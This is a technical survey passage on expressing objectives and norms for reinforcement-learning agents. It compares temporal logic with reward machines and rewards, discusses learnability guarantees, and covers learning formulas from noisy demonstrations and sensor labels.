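Restraining bolts attach numerical penalties to temporal formulas because a formula alone sorts runs into good and bad without ranking the runs within each group. Reward functions rank runs easily but can't express some other objectives. Researchers have worked out which objectives each notation can express, and which of these an agent can reliably learn to pursue in an unfamiliar environment.

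### What each notation can express

*On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 formalisms for stating an objective. It treats an objective as a ranking of all policies from best to worst. One formalism expresses at least as much as another if, in every environment, it can produce every ranking that the other can. The paper compares whole rankings because training often stops short of the best policy, so the objective also needs to rank imperfect policies against each other.

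A Markov reward depends only on the latest step. Reward machines, which add an automaton's memory, can express everything that Markov rewards can, and more. LTL can express some rankings that reward machines cannot, but it misses some that even a Markov reward can express. Other notations on the list can express everything these three can, but Subramani and colleagues suspect that nobody can optimise them in general. The comparison does not measure transfer, since it allows the designer to write a new formula or reward for each environment.

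One of their examples has two states, which could be a dry room and a flooded one. At each step the robot can stay in the dry room or go through a door into the flooded one, from which it can never return. The rule is G ¬flooded. A robot that always stays satisfies it with probability 1. A robot that goes through the door with some fixed probability per step, however small, will eventually go through, so it satisfies the rule with probability 0. The formula therefore ranks staying first and all the other policies equal last.

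No discounted reward produces this ranking. Suppose the robot earns 1 for each step it begins in the dry room, with γ = 0.9. Staying forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, and leaving at once is worth 1. Leaving with probability 0.001 per step is worth 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.999), or about 9.91. As the probability of leaving shrinks to zero, the policy's value approaches 10. Under any other discounted reward, the value would also approach that of staying, so if all the risky policies tied, staying would have to tie with them. The same is true of reward machines.

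This failure is mild because the reward still makes staying the best policy. The reward only fails to rank a robot that hardly ever risks the door equally with one that walks straight through, and few people would want them ranked equally.

Markov rewards have a more serious gap. As the water rule showed, they cannot take earlier steps into account, while LTL and reward machines can.

LTL cannot express some objectives even when there is only one state and three actions. For example, a robot in a library can whisper, talk or shout, and whispering is better than talking, which is better than shouting. If the robot always takes the same action, only one run is possible, and a formula is either true or false of that run. A formula therefore cannot rank all three policies, because it has only two possible values. Rewards of 1, 0 and −1 for whispering, talking and shouting give the correct ranking.

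Some objectives can't be expressed in either notation. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas required their drone to avoid a playground with a probability of at least 75%. If 80% and 90% are equally acceptable, no score for individual runs can express the requirement, because a policy's average score keeps rising as good runs become more likely. Subramani and colleagues prove this for all objectives that score runs and take the average, including LTL, Markov rewards and reward machines. Such a threshold has to be a separate constraint, as it was for the drone.

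### Norms of degree

Many everyday norms, such as "keep the noise low" and "do not be much later than promised", resemble the library example in having no sharp boundary. A formula needs one, such as the 50-decibel limit in G(noise ≤ 50). Under this formula, a robot that reaches 51 decibels for one second violates the norm just as a robot that drills all night does, and a robot that hums at 49 decibels satisfies it as fully as a silent one. A program that learns thresholds from demonstrations will always produce a number, even if the demonstrators never had one in mind.

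Satisfaction margins restore some of the missing detail. The margin here is 50 minus the loudest noise of the night in decibels, so a robot that vacuums all night at 79 decibels (margin −29) ranks above one that slams a single door at 80 (margin −30). Kasenberg and Scheutz's violation cost has the opposite fault, since it counts the noisy steps but does not measure how loud they were.

Lateness has a margin only if the designer supplies the delay as a number. The yes-or-no proposition "arrived" can show that the robot is late, but not by how much. If the formula instead uses a signal for minutes of delay, the condition (delay ≤ 10) has a margin of −1 when the robot is 11 minutes late and −170 when it is three hours late.

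Combining the two norms causes another problem, because the margin of a conjunction is the smaller of the two margins. A robot that is 5 decibels too loud and 4 minutes late has a margin of −5, and arriving on time would not improve it. Somebody has to choose a weight that sets how many minutes of lateness count as much as one decibel of excess noise.

Several methods for training agents now combine formulas with numbers. *Adaptive Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) traces rewards based on satisfaction margins back to work from 2017. *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (2026) uses STL formulas to generate the events that a reward machine takes as input, and acknowledges that choosing rewards for complex objectives is still a challenge.

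Ranking norms by strict priority, as Hatschka and colleagues do, avoids the need for weights. It can also express rankings of policies that weights cannot, because Subramani and colleagues prove that some priority rankings cannot be reproduced by assigning each policy a single number. But strict priority can lead to extreme choices. If safety always comes before punctuality, a robot will accept a three-hour delay to reduce the chance of a collision from two in a million to one in a million.

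Counting is another difficulty. To enforce "return as many tools as you borrow", an automaton needs a separate state for each possible number of unreturned tools, so a finite automaton can enforce the rule only if that number has a limit. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (2025) describes reward machines with richer memory, including versions that handle numbers.

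### When "always" is too much to ask

Real robots usually can't avoid all risk, as the robot in the flooded-room example could. If each step has an unavoidable 0.1% chance of error, a rule of the form "always p" holds for all 1,000 steps of a run with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. The table shows how this probability changes with the error rate and the length of the run.

| Chance of error per step | Survives 1,000 steps | Survives 10,000 steps | Survives an unlimited run |
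|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 90% | 37% | 0 |
| 0.1% | 37% | 0.005% | 0 |
| 1% | 0.004% | practically 0 | 0 |

Over an unlimited run, every policy has zero probability of satisfying the formula, so maximising that probability does not favour the robot that errs once in 10,000 steps over the one that errs once in 100. The violation cost still distinguishes them because it includes errors after the first.

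Guo and colleagues' agent, one of the better agents at following formulas, broke a standing prohibition in 7% of its runs. If the risk stays the same, the chance of at least one violation in ten runs is about 52%.

### Two buildings that look the same

Even when a formula ranks policies well, an agent in a new environment may be unable to tell whether it has found a good one. In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) asked whether agents that learn from a formula can have the same guarantee as agents that learn from discounted rewards. The guarantee is that, after a certain number of trial steps, the agent's policy is within ε of the best one with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of steps may depend on ε, δ and the number of states and actions, but not on the transition probabilities, which the agent does not know.

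They prove that this is possible if and only if a finite horizon decides the formula, meaning that for some number H, the first H steps of any run determine whether the run satisfies it. The formula p ∧ X p meets this condition because the first two steps determine whether it holds. G p, F p and the water rule do not meet it.

The proof uses pairs of nearly identical environments. In a simple version, the agent stands in a hall with two buttons. In one environment, each press of button 1 has probability p of sending the agent to room h for good, and each press of button 2 has the same probability of sending it to room q for good. Otherwise, the agent stays in the hall. In the other environment, the buttons are swapped. The task is F h, "eventually reach h".

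Pressing the right button over and over reaches h with probability 1, and pressing the wrong one never does. Until the agent has left the hall at least once, the buildings look the same and it can only guess. In N presses, its chance of leaving is at most 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. To meet the guarantee in both buildings, it therefore needs

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p).

For δ = 0.1, this is 161 presses if p is 1%, 1,609 if p is 0.1%, and about 1.6 million if p is one in a million. Since p can be arbitrarily small, no fixed number of presses is enough for every building. The prohibition G ¬q has the same problem.

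Yang and colleagues extend the argument to every formula for which no fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether it holds. Each of these formulas has a run that could repeat itself indefinitely while the outcome remains open. Under the water rule, for instance, a robot can stay dry for any number of steps and then get wet and recharge. The existing learning algorithms that Yang and colleagues tested on the two-button task needed more and more samples as p fell.

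A rule can therefore remain correct in a new building even though no fixed amount of practice there guarantees a nearly optimal policy. If a robot slips on average once in 10,000 crossings of a corridor, it has a 90% chance of crossing 1,000 times without slipping. A robot that must never slip could easily choose this corridor over a perfectly safe one.

The theorem is about learning to act on a given formula, not learning the formula from demonstrations. It is also a worst-case result, so it doesn't predict that agents will usually fail. The same problem can arise with rewards. Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi note in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (2023) that an undiscounted average reward over an unlimited run is just as sensitive to small probabilities.

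Discounted rewards avoid this problem because they give so little weight to the distant future. With γ = 0.99 and p at one in a million, a reward of 1 for reaching h has an expected discounted value of about 0.0001 if the agent presses the right button and zero if it presses the wrong one. Both policies are nearly optimal, so the guarantee is easy to meet, but an agent that meets it may never reach h.

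### Objectives that settle down

In *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023) generalise the positive half of the result. They call an objective uniformly continuous if, for any tolerance, there is a number of steps after which the rest of the run cannot change the score by more than that tolerance. An agent can learn any such objective with a guarantee. They prove this by cutting the run off at that point and applying a known algorithm for tasks of fixed length.

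To do this with a finite amount of computation, the agent also needs the objective to be computable, meaning that a program can calculate the score as precisely as required by reading a long enough part of a run. Every computable objective is uniformly continuous, so computability alone is enough.

If a reward machine gives rewards between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.9, rewards after the first 66 steps change the discounted total by less than 0.01. No fixed number of steps is enough to estimate the value of "always p" this closely, because a run can satisfy p for a million steps and then violate it, which drops the value from 1 to 0. A discounted penalty for entering the "broken" state of the water automaton can be estimated from a fixed number of steps, so an agent can learn it with a guarantee.

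The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and it guarantees only that the number of samples needed is finite, which may be too many in practice. The general proof treats every possible history as a separate state. For a grid with 25 tiles, four actions and 66 steps, that is about 10¹³² histories. Product models avoid this for reward machines because they store only the automaton's memory.

### Deadlines, discounts and known dynamics

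Finite-trace logic (LTLf) does not solve the problem if the length of the runs is unknown. Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* that LTLf goals amount to reaching certain states, which is the kind of goal in the two-button task. The agent gets a guarantee only with a known limit, such as "reach h within 100 steps", and the formula then does not constrain what happens later. A rule that forbids a robot to recharge while wet during the first 100 steps allows it to do so at step 101. This matters little if the robot works fixed shifts and starts each one dry.

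Discounting removes the sharp deadline. In the geometric version of LTL that Littman and colleagues proposed, each temporal operator expires after a random number of steps, so "always" means "until this operator expires". Yang and colleagues prove that agents can learn such objectives with a guarantee. *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (2023) gives a learning algorithm with a similar guarantee for another discounted version of LTL.

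The ranking of policies can then depend on the expiry rate. Suppose one route has a 1% risk of breaking the rule at the start and none afterwards, while another has a 0.01% risk at every step. If the rule lasts ten steps on average, the second route is better, with a success rate of 99.9% against 99%. If it lasts 10,000 steps on average, the second route's success rate falls to about 50%, and under ordinary "always" it is zero. The designer therefore has to choose an expiry rate, which matters as much as the discount factor does in a reward function.

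Other methods use discount factors that approach 1, so that the best policy eventually becomes the best one for the original formula. For some of these methods, a discount factor close enough to 1 exists, but it depends on the unknown transition probabilities. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (Shao, 2025) criticises existing methods with optimality guarantees because it is unclear how to choose such settings in practice and because they need so many samples.

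The last option is to keep the formula and supply information about the environment. Perez and colleagues give the learner a "recurrence time", which is roughly how long a run takes to settle into the states where it will remain and visit each of them twice. Their algorithm then needs only a reasonable (polynomial) number of samples. Someone who knows only the smallest transition probability can calculate an upper limit on the recurrence time, but the limit may be too large to be useful. For 25 states, a smallest probability of 10% and ε = 0.05, it is about 2 × 10²⁷ steps.

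This makes transfer harder because somebody has to know this about the new building, where the frequency of rare slips is often uncertain. An agent can still learn efficiently in practice without knowing it. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) reports better sample efficiency than the traditional model-free approach for both finite and infinite horizons.

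Palasamudram and colleagues have the agent guess the smallest probability instead. It starts with 1/2, then tries 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and shrinks ε and δ at the same rate. If the true value is 0.001, the guess is low enough from the tenth stage on. Once ε is also smaller than the gap between the best policy and the next best, any policy that meets the guarantee must be optimal. The permitted failure probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail, and from some stage on the agent produces only optimal policies. But neither the agent nor its operator can tell when the agent has reached that stage.

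## Mistaken demonstrations and misread symbols

Bad data can stop a program from learning a norm, even one that a short formula expresses exactly. A demonstrator may make a mistake, such as driving onto a charger while wet, or may do everything right while a sensor reports a puddle that isn't there. The demonstrator's mistake affects only what the program learns, but the sensor's misreading is an error in the labelling function, so it can also cause the robot to misapply the rule later.

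### One slip can eliminate the true rule

Many formula learners, including the program of Cho and colleagues, accept only formulas that every demonstration satisfies, so they reject the true rule if even one demonstration breaks it by mistake. If 5% of demonstrations contain such a mistake, the chance that 20 demonstrations are all clean is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. For 100 demonstrations, the number in Cho and colleagues' wiping and peg tasks, the chance would fall to 0.6%, and the learner would almost certainly reject the true rule.

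Allowing some errors reverses this. The table shows the chance that the true rule stays within the permitted number of violations.

| Demonstrations | No violations allowed | Up to 10% allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 36% | 92% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 99% |

A learner that rejects the true rule because of a mistake in a demonstration may instead return a weaker rule that permits the mistake, or a longer one that treats it as an exception.

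### Allowing misclassified examples

*Learning Linear Temporal Properties from Noisy Data* (Gaglione, Neider and colleagues, 2021) presents a program that learns a formula from sequences labelled good or bad. The user sets the share of sequences that the formula may misclassify, and the program returns the smallest formula within that limit, measured by the number of distinct subformulas.

The program starts with formulas of size 1 and turns the search into a list of yes-or-no conditions. The compulsory conditions are that the symbols form a proper formula and that its truth at each step follows from the meaning of its operators. Each example also adds an optional condition, that the formula classifies it as labelled. A MaxSAT solver then meets all the compulsory conditions and as many of the optional ones as it can. If the formula still misclassifies too many examples, the program tries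 the next size up.

Gaglione and colleagues tested this on 148 sets of 12 to 1,000 sequences, generated from common LTL patterns. They then flipped up to 5% of the labels in each set and ran the tests again, with a limit of 15 minutes per run.

| Errors allowed | Clean labels: timeouts, average size | Flipped labels: timeouts, average size |
|---|---|---|
| None (earlier method) | 36, 3.8 | 124, 6.0 |
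| 5% | 27, 2.9 | 87, 3.0 |
| 10% | 26, 2.6 | 40, 2.5 |

The earlier method failed on most of the noisy sets. Many runs with the 5% allowance also timed out, presumably because the flipped labels used up most of the allowance. A second version of the program arranges small formulas in a decision tree. At its fastest setting it timed out on only 38 noisy sets, but its formulas averaged 57 in size, too large to read easily.

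These tests measured speed and formula size, not whether the program had found the right pattern. The results for clean labels suggest a danger, because the earlier method returns the smallest formula with no errors, so any smaller formula must misclassify some correctly labelled examples. If 8 of 100 labelled runs break the water rule, a learner that may get 10% wrong can return "always true" and ignore the rule. The decision-tree version guards against this by giving the good and bad examples equal total weight, however few bad ones there are.

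### Learning from good examples only

A norm learner may have no examples of bad behavior. In that case, the formula "always true" fits the data perfectly, and so does a formula that lists the demonstrations and forbids everything else. Gold proved in 1967 that a learner cannot exactly identify automata or formulas of this general kind from good examples alone, however many it sees.

*Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only* (Roy, Gaglione and colleagues, 2022) looks for a formula between these extremes. The user sets a maximum size, which rules out long lists of examples. Among the formulas within that size that fit every example, the program looks for one with no stricter alternative. It starts with "always true" and replaces its current formula whenever it finds a stricter one that fits. If a candidate isn't stricter, the program finds a sequence that the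 candidate allows and the current formula forbids, and adds it to a list of bad examples.

Roy and colleagues tested the method on 12 common patterns, with 10,000 good sequences for each. To save time, they compared formulas only on short sequences, so the method was no longer guaranteed to find a strictest formula. The learned formula was at least as strict as the true one for five patterns. For the other seven, it allowed something that the true formula forbids, even though none of the examples contained a mistake.

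The program learned from simulated drone flights that a change in yaw always comes with a change in roll. This is probably a fact about how the drone turns rather than a rule anyone wanted it to follow. A program that prefers stricter formulas will learn any such regularity that fits within the size limit. Every example must also satisfy the formula, so a single demonstration that breaks the true rule by mistake still eliminates that rule.

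A learner of everyday norms therefore has to tolerate mistakes in the demonstrations and have a reason to prefer strict rules. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues and Shah and colleagues address both needs by giving a rule a higher score when it fits the demonstrations well and a lower one when random behaviour would easily satisfy it.

### A detector that is 99% accurate

Suppose a robot must always avoid water, and its detector reports water by mistake in 1% of dry steps. A safe run of 50 steps has a 0.99⁵⁰, or 61%, chance of producing no false alarm, so the other 39% of safe runs appear to break the rule. With 20 safe runs, the chance that none appears to break it is about one in 23,000. A learner that allows no violations would almost certainly reject the true rule, and even allowing violations in 10% of runs would be far too strict.

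For the same reason, "eventually reach a charger" can appear true when it is false. If a charger detector has the same false alarm rate, 39% of 50-step runs that never reach a charger will seem to have reached one.

Rare events make detections less reliable still. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, give the example of an office with 108 cells, two of which have coffee machines. The sensor detects coffee 99% of the time when it is there and stays silent 99% of the time when it isn't. When the sensor reports coffee, the chance that coffee is really there is

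(0.99 × 2) / (0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 106) ≈ 65%.

### Tracking what has probably happened

A robot with unreliable symbols can track a probability for each state of its automaton instead of assuming it is in a particular one. *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compares three ways of tracking progress through a known reward machine when the symbols are uncertain.

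The naive method treats the most likely reading at each step as fact. In one test, an agent had to drive to a package and back without running a red light. Its camera faced forwards, so it couldn't see the light when reversing into the junction. The naive agent often ran the red light in reverse because it could not represent the possibility that it had just broken the rule.

The second method updates the probabilities after every reading but treats the readings as independent. This causes errors when several readings depend on the same uncertain fact. If a mining robot estimates a 30% chance that a cell contains gold, then after digging there k times it assigns a probability of 1 − 0.7ᵏ to having found gold, which is 51% after two attempts and 97% after ten. The correct probability stays at 30%, because digging again doesn't change whether the cell contains gold. In Li and colleagues' tests,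 the robot dug repeatedly in the same place and then went to deliver the gold it had supposedly found. A cleaning robot using this method often stayed outside the kitchen while the probability it assigned to the kitchen being clean kept rising.

This method also cannot correct a mistaken estimate that a rule was broken. If a robot assigns a 50% probability to having recharged while wet, and later evidence shows for certain that it was dry, the probability of the "broken" state should fall to zero. The updates can never lower that probability, because no transition leads out of "broken".

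The third method trains a neural network to predict the automaton's state directly from the whole history, so it can learn which readings go together. It nearly matched an agent with perfect labels in all four test environments, while agents with an ordinary learned memory made little progress. However, the network needed correct labels during training and works only for the reward machine it was trained on.

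### Learning the machine from noisy symbols

Li and colleagues supplied the reward machine, whereas Parac and colleagues' program learns it from unreliable symbols. The program turns each uncertain recording into ten definite ones by sampling every symbol according to its probability. ILASP, the rule learner mentioned earlier, then searches for a simple machine that fits most of these recordings, giving more weight to those that occur often. The agent trains with this machine, and the program learns a new one if the machine too often mispredicts whether the agent succeeded.

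Parac and colleagues tested the program with detections that were 100%, 90% or 80% reliable. In most tests, only the detector for the first required event was unreliable. On three office tasks and three tasks of touching coloured balls, the agent usually did about as well as one with a hand-written machine. The exception was visiting four places in order, where performance fell at 80% reliability, mainly because of one difficult set of maps. An earlier learner that treated every detection as correct did well on the office tasks with perfect sensors but much worse with noisy ones.

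With every sensor at 80% reliability, the agent performed well on sequences of up to three places, worse on four and much worse on five. Parac and colleagues explain that error-free recordings become exponentially rarer as the task gets longer. If each required visit has an 80% chance of being read correctly, the chance that all are read correctly is 51% for three visits and 33% for five. Noise also slowed the search. For the four-place task, ILASP took less than 1% of the training time with perfect sensors and 27% on average at 80% reliability.

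The program treats repeated readings as independent, so it has the same flaw as Li and colleagues' second method. In Parac and colleagues' example, the estimated probability that an agent has found coffee rises from 65% after one reading to 96% after three identical readings while the agent stays in one cell. They report that this made little difference in their experiments. A larger limitation for learning norms is that the program is always given the true outcome of each attempt, whereas someone watching other people usually can't be certain whether an attempt succeeded or failed.

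### A correct formula in a new building

Misreadings matter most for transfer, because a puddle detector trained on pale tiles may fail on dark carpet even though the rule against recharging while wet stays the same. Suppose that in each of 100 shifts, a robot gets wet once and comes to a charger before it comes to a drying tile. If it detects 99% of puddles in the original building, it will recharge while wet about once. If it detects only 70% in a new building, it will do so about 30 times. Its log will show no violations in either building, because the log leaves out the puddles it missed.

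False alarms are easier to notice because they keep the robot from recharging, but they can make the rule useless. If shiny floors raise the false alarm rate from 1% to 5%, the share of safe 50-step runs that appear to break an "always avoid" rule rises from 39% to 92%.

Most formula-following agents are given a correct labelling function, as *PlatoLTL* acknowledges, so their success rates on new formulas and layouts don't show how well they would perform when symbols are misread. Li and colleagues' best method would need a separate network for each new formula, so it doesn't solve this problem. Their first two methods can use one general-purpose labeller for many formulas. In the traffic test, GPT-4o, with no training on the task, labelled nearly as well as a purpose-built classifier.

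A correct formula can also help repair the labels. *Time to Reason* (2026) describes systems that learn what symbols look like from a known rule and sequences of images, each marked as compliant or not. In a factory, the rule might be "do not package until inspection has been completed". If the system mistakes one stage for another, it may judge a compliant sequence to be a violation, and the mismatch can be used to correct its perception. In a new building, somebody could therefore label whole runs instead of every puddle. But a misreading that doesn't change the verdict on any run would go uncorrected.

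### Formulas and rewards under the same noise

Noise usually affects a sum of rewards more gradually than it affects a yes-or-no rule. Suppose a robot loses one point for every step at which its detector reports water, and the detector gives a false alarm on 1% of dry steps and misses water on 1% of wet ones. In runs of 50 steps, a careful robot that stays dry loses 0.5 points on average, and a careless one that spends ten steps in water loses 10.3. In runs of 500 steps, again with ten in water for the careless robot, they lose 5 and 14.8, so the difference is still 9.8. Under the formula "always avoid water", the careful robot appears to comply in 61% of the short runs but only 0.7% of the long ones. The careless robot almost never appears to comply in either, so the formula barely distinguishes the two robots in long runs.

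The advantage comes from counting violations, and Kasenberg and Scheutz's violation cost does this for formulas too. A reward that depends on whether an automaton has reached the "broken" state is as fragile as the formula, because a single false alarm can put the automaton in that state.

Noise can also be hard to detect in a learned reward. Suppose demonstrators always choose a dry route over an equally long wet one, but the detector wrongly reports water on 1% of their trips. Under the usual model of slightly random choice, if the wet route carries a penalty of r, people choose it with probability 1/(1 + eʳ). The learner therefore infers a penalty of ln 99, or about 4.6, whereas clean data would have pushed the penalty as high as the program allowed. If the robot loses 1 unit of reward for each metre travelled, it will wade through water on any new map where this saves more than 4.6 metres.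 A mild dislike of water could produce the same penalty, so the number alone does not reveal that the detector was faulty.

A formula learner that allows no errors is more likely to fail visibly on such data, by running out of time or returning a strangely long formula. One that allows a few errors can return "never enter water", which is correct if the 1% were misreadings but wrong if people did sometimes wade through.

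The reward signal can also be noisy. Corazza, Gavran and Neider (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines*, point out that existing algorithms for learning reward machines assume exact rewards. If the same event earns a reward of 0.98 once and 1.03 the next time, these algorithms may treat the two rewards as different outcomes. Stochastic reward machines allow the reward for an event to vary at random, and in two case studies the paper's algorithm did better than existing methods.

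Parac and colleagues gave the same noisy symbols to learners with and without a reward machine. The learner without one, which used a recurrent neural network as its memory, failed on all the office tasks and on the longest ball task. It failed on them with perfect sensors too, so noise was not the main cause. It also learned to act by trial and error instead of learning a reward function from demonstrations, so the experiment doesn't show whether noise harms learned formulas or learned rewards more.
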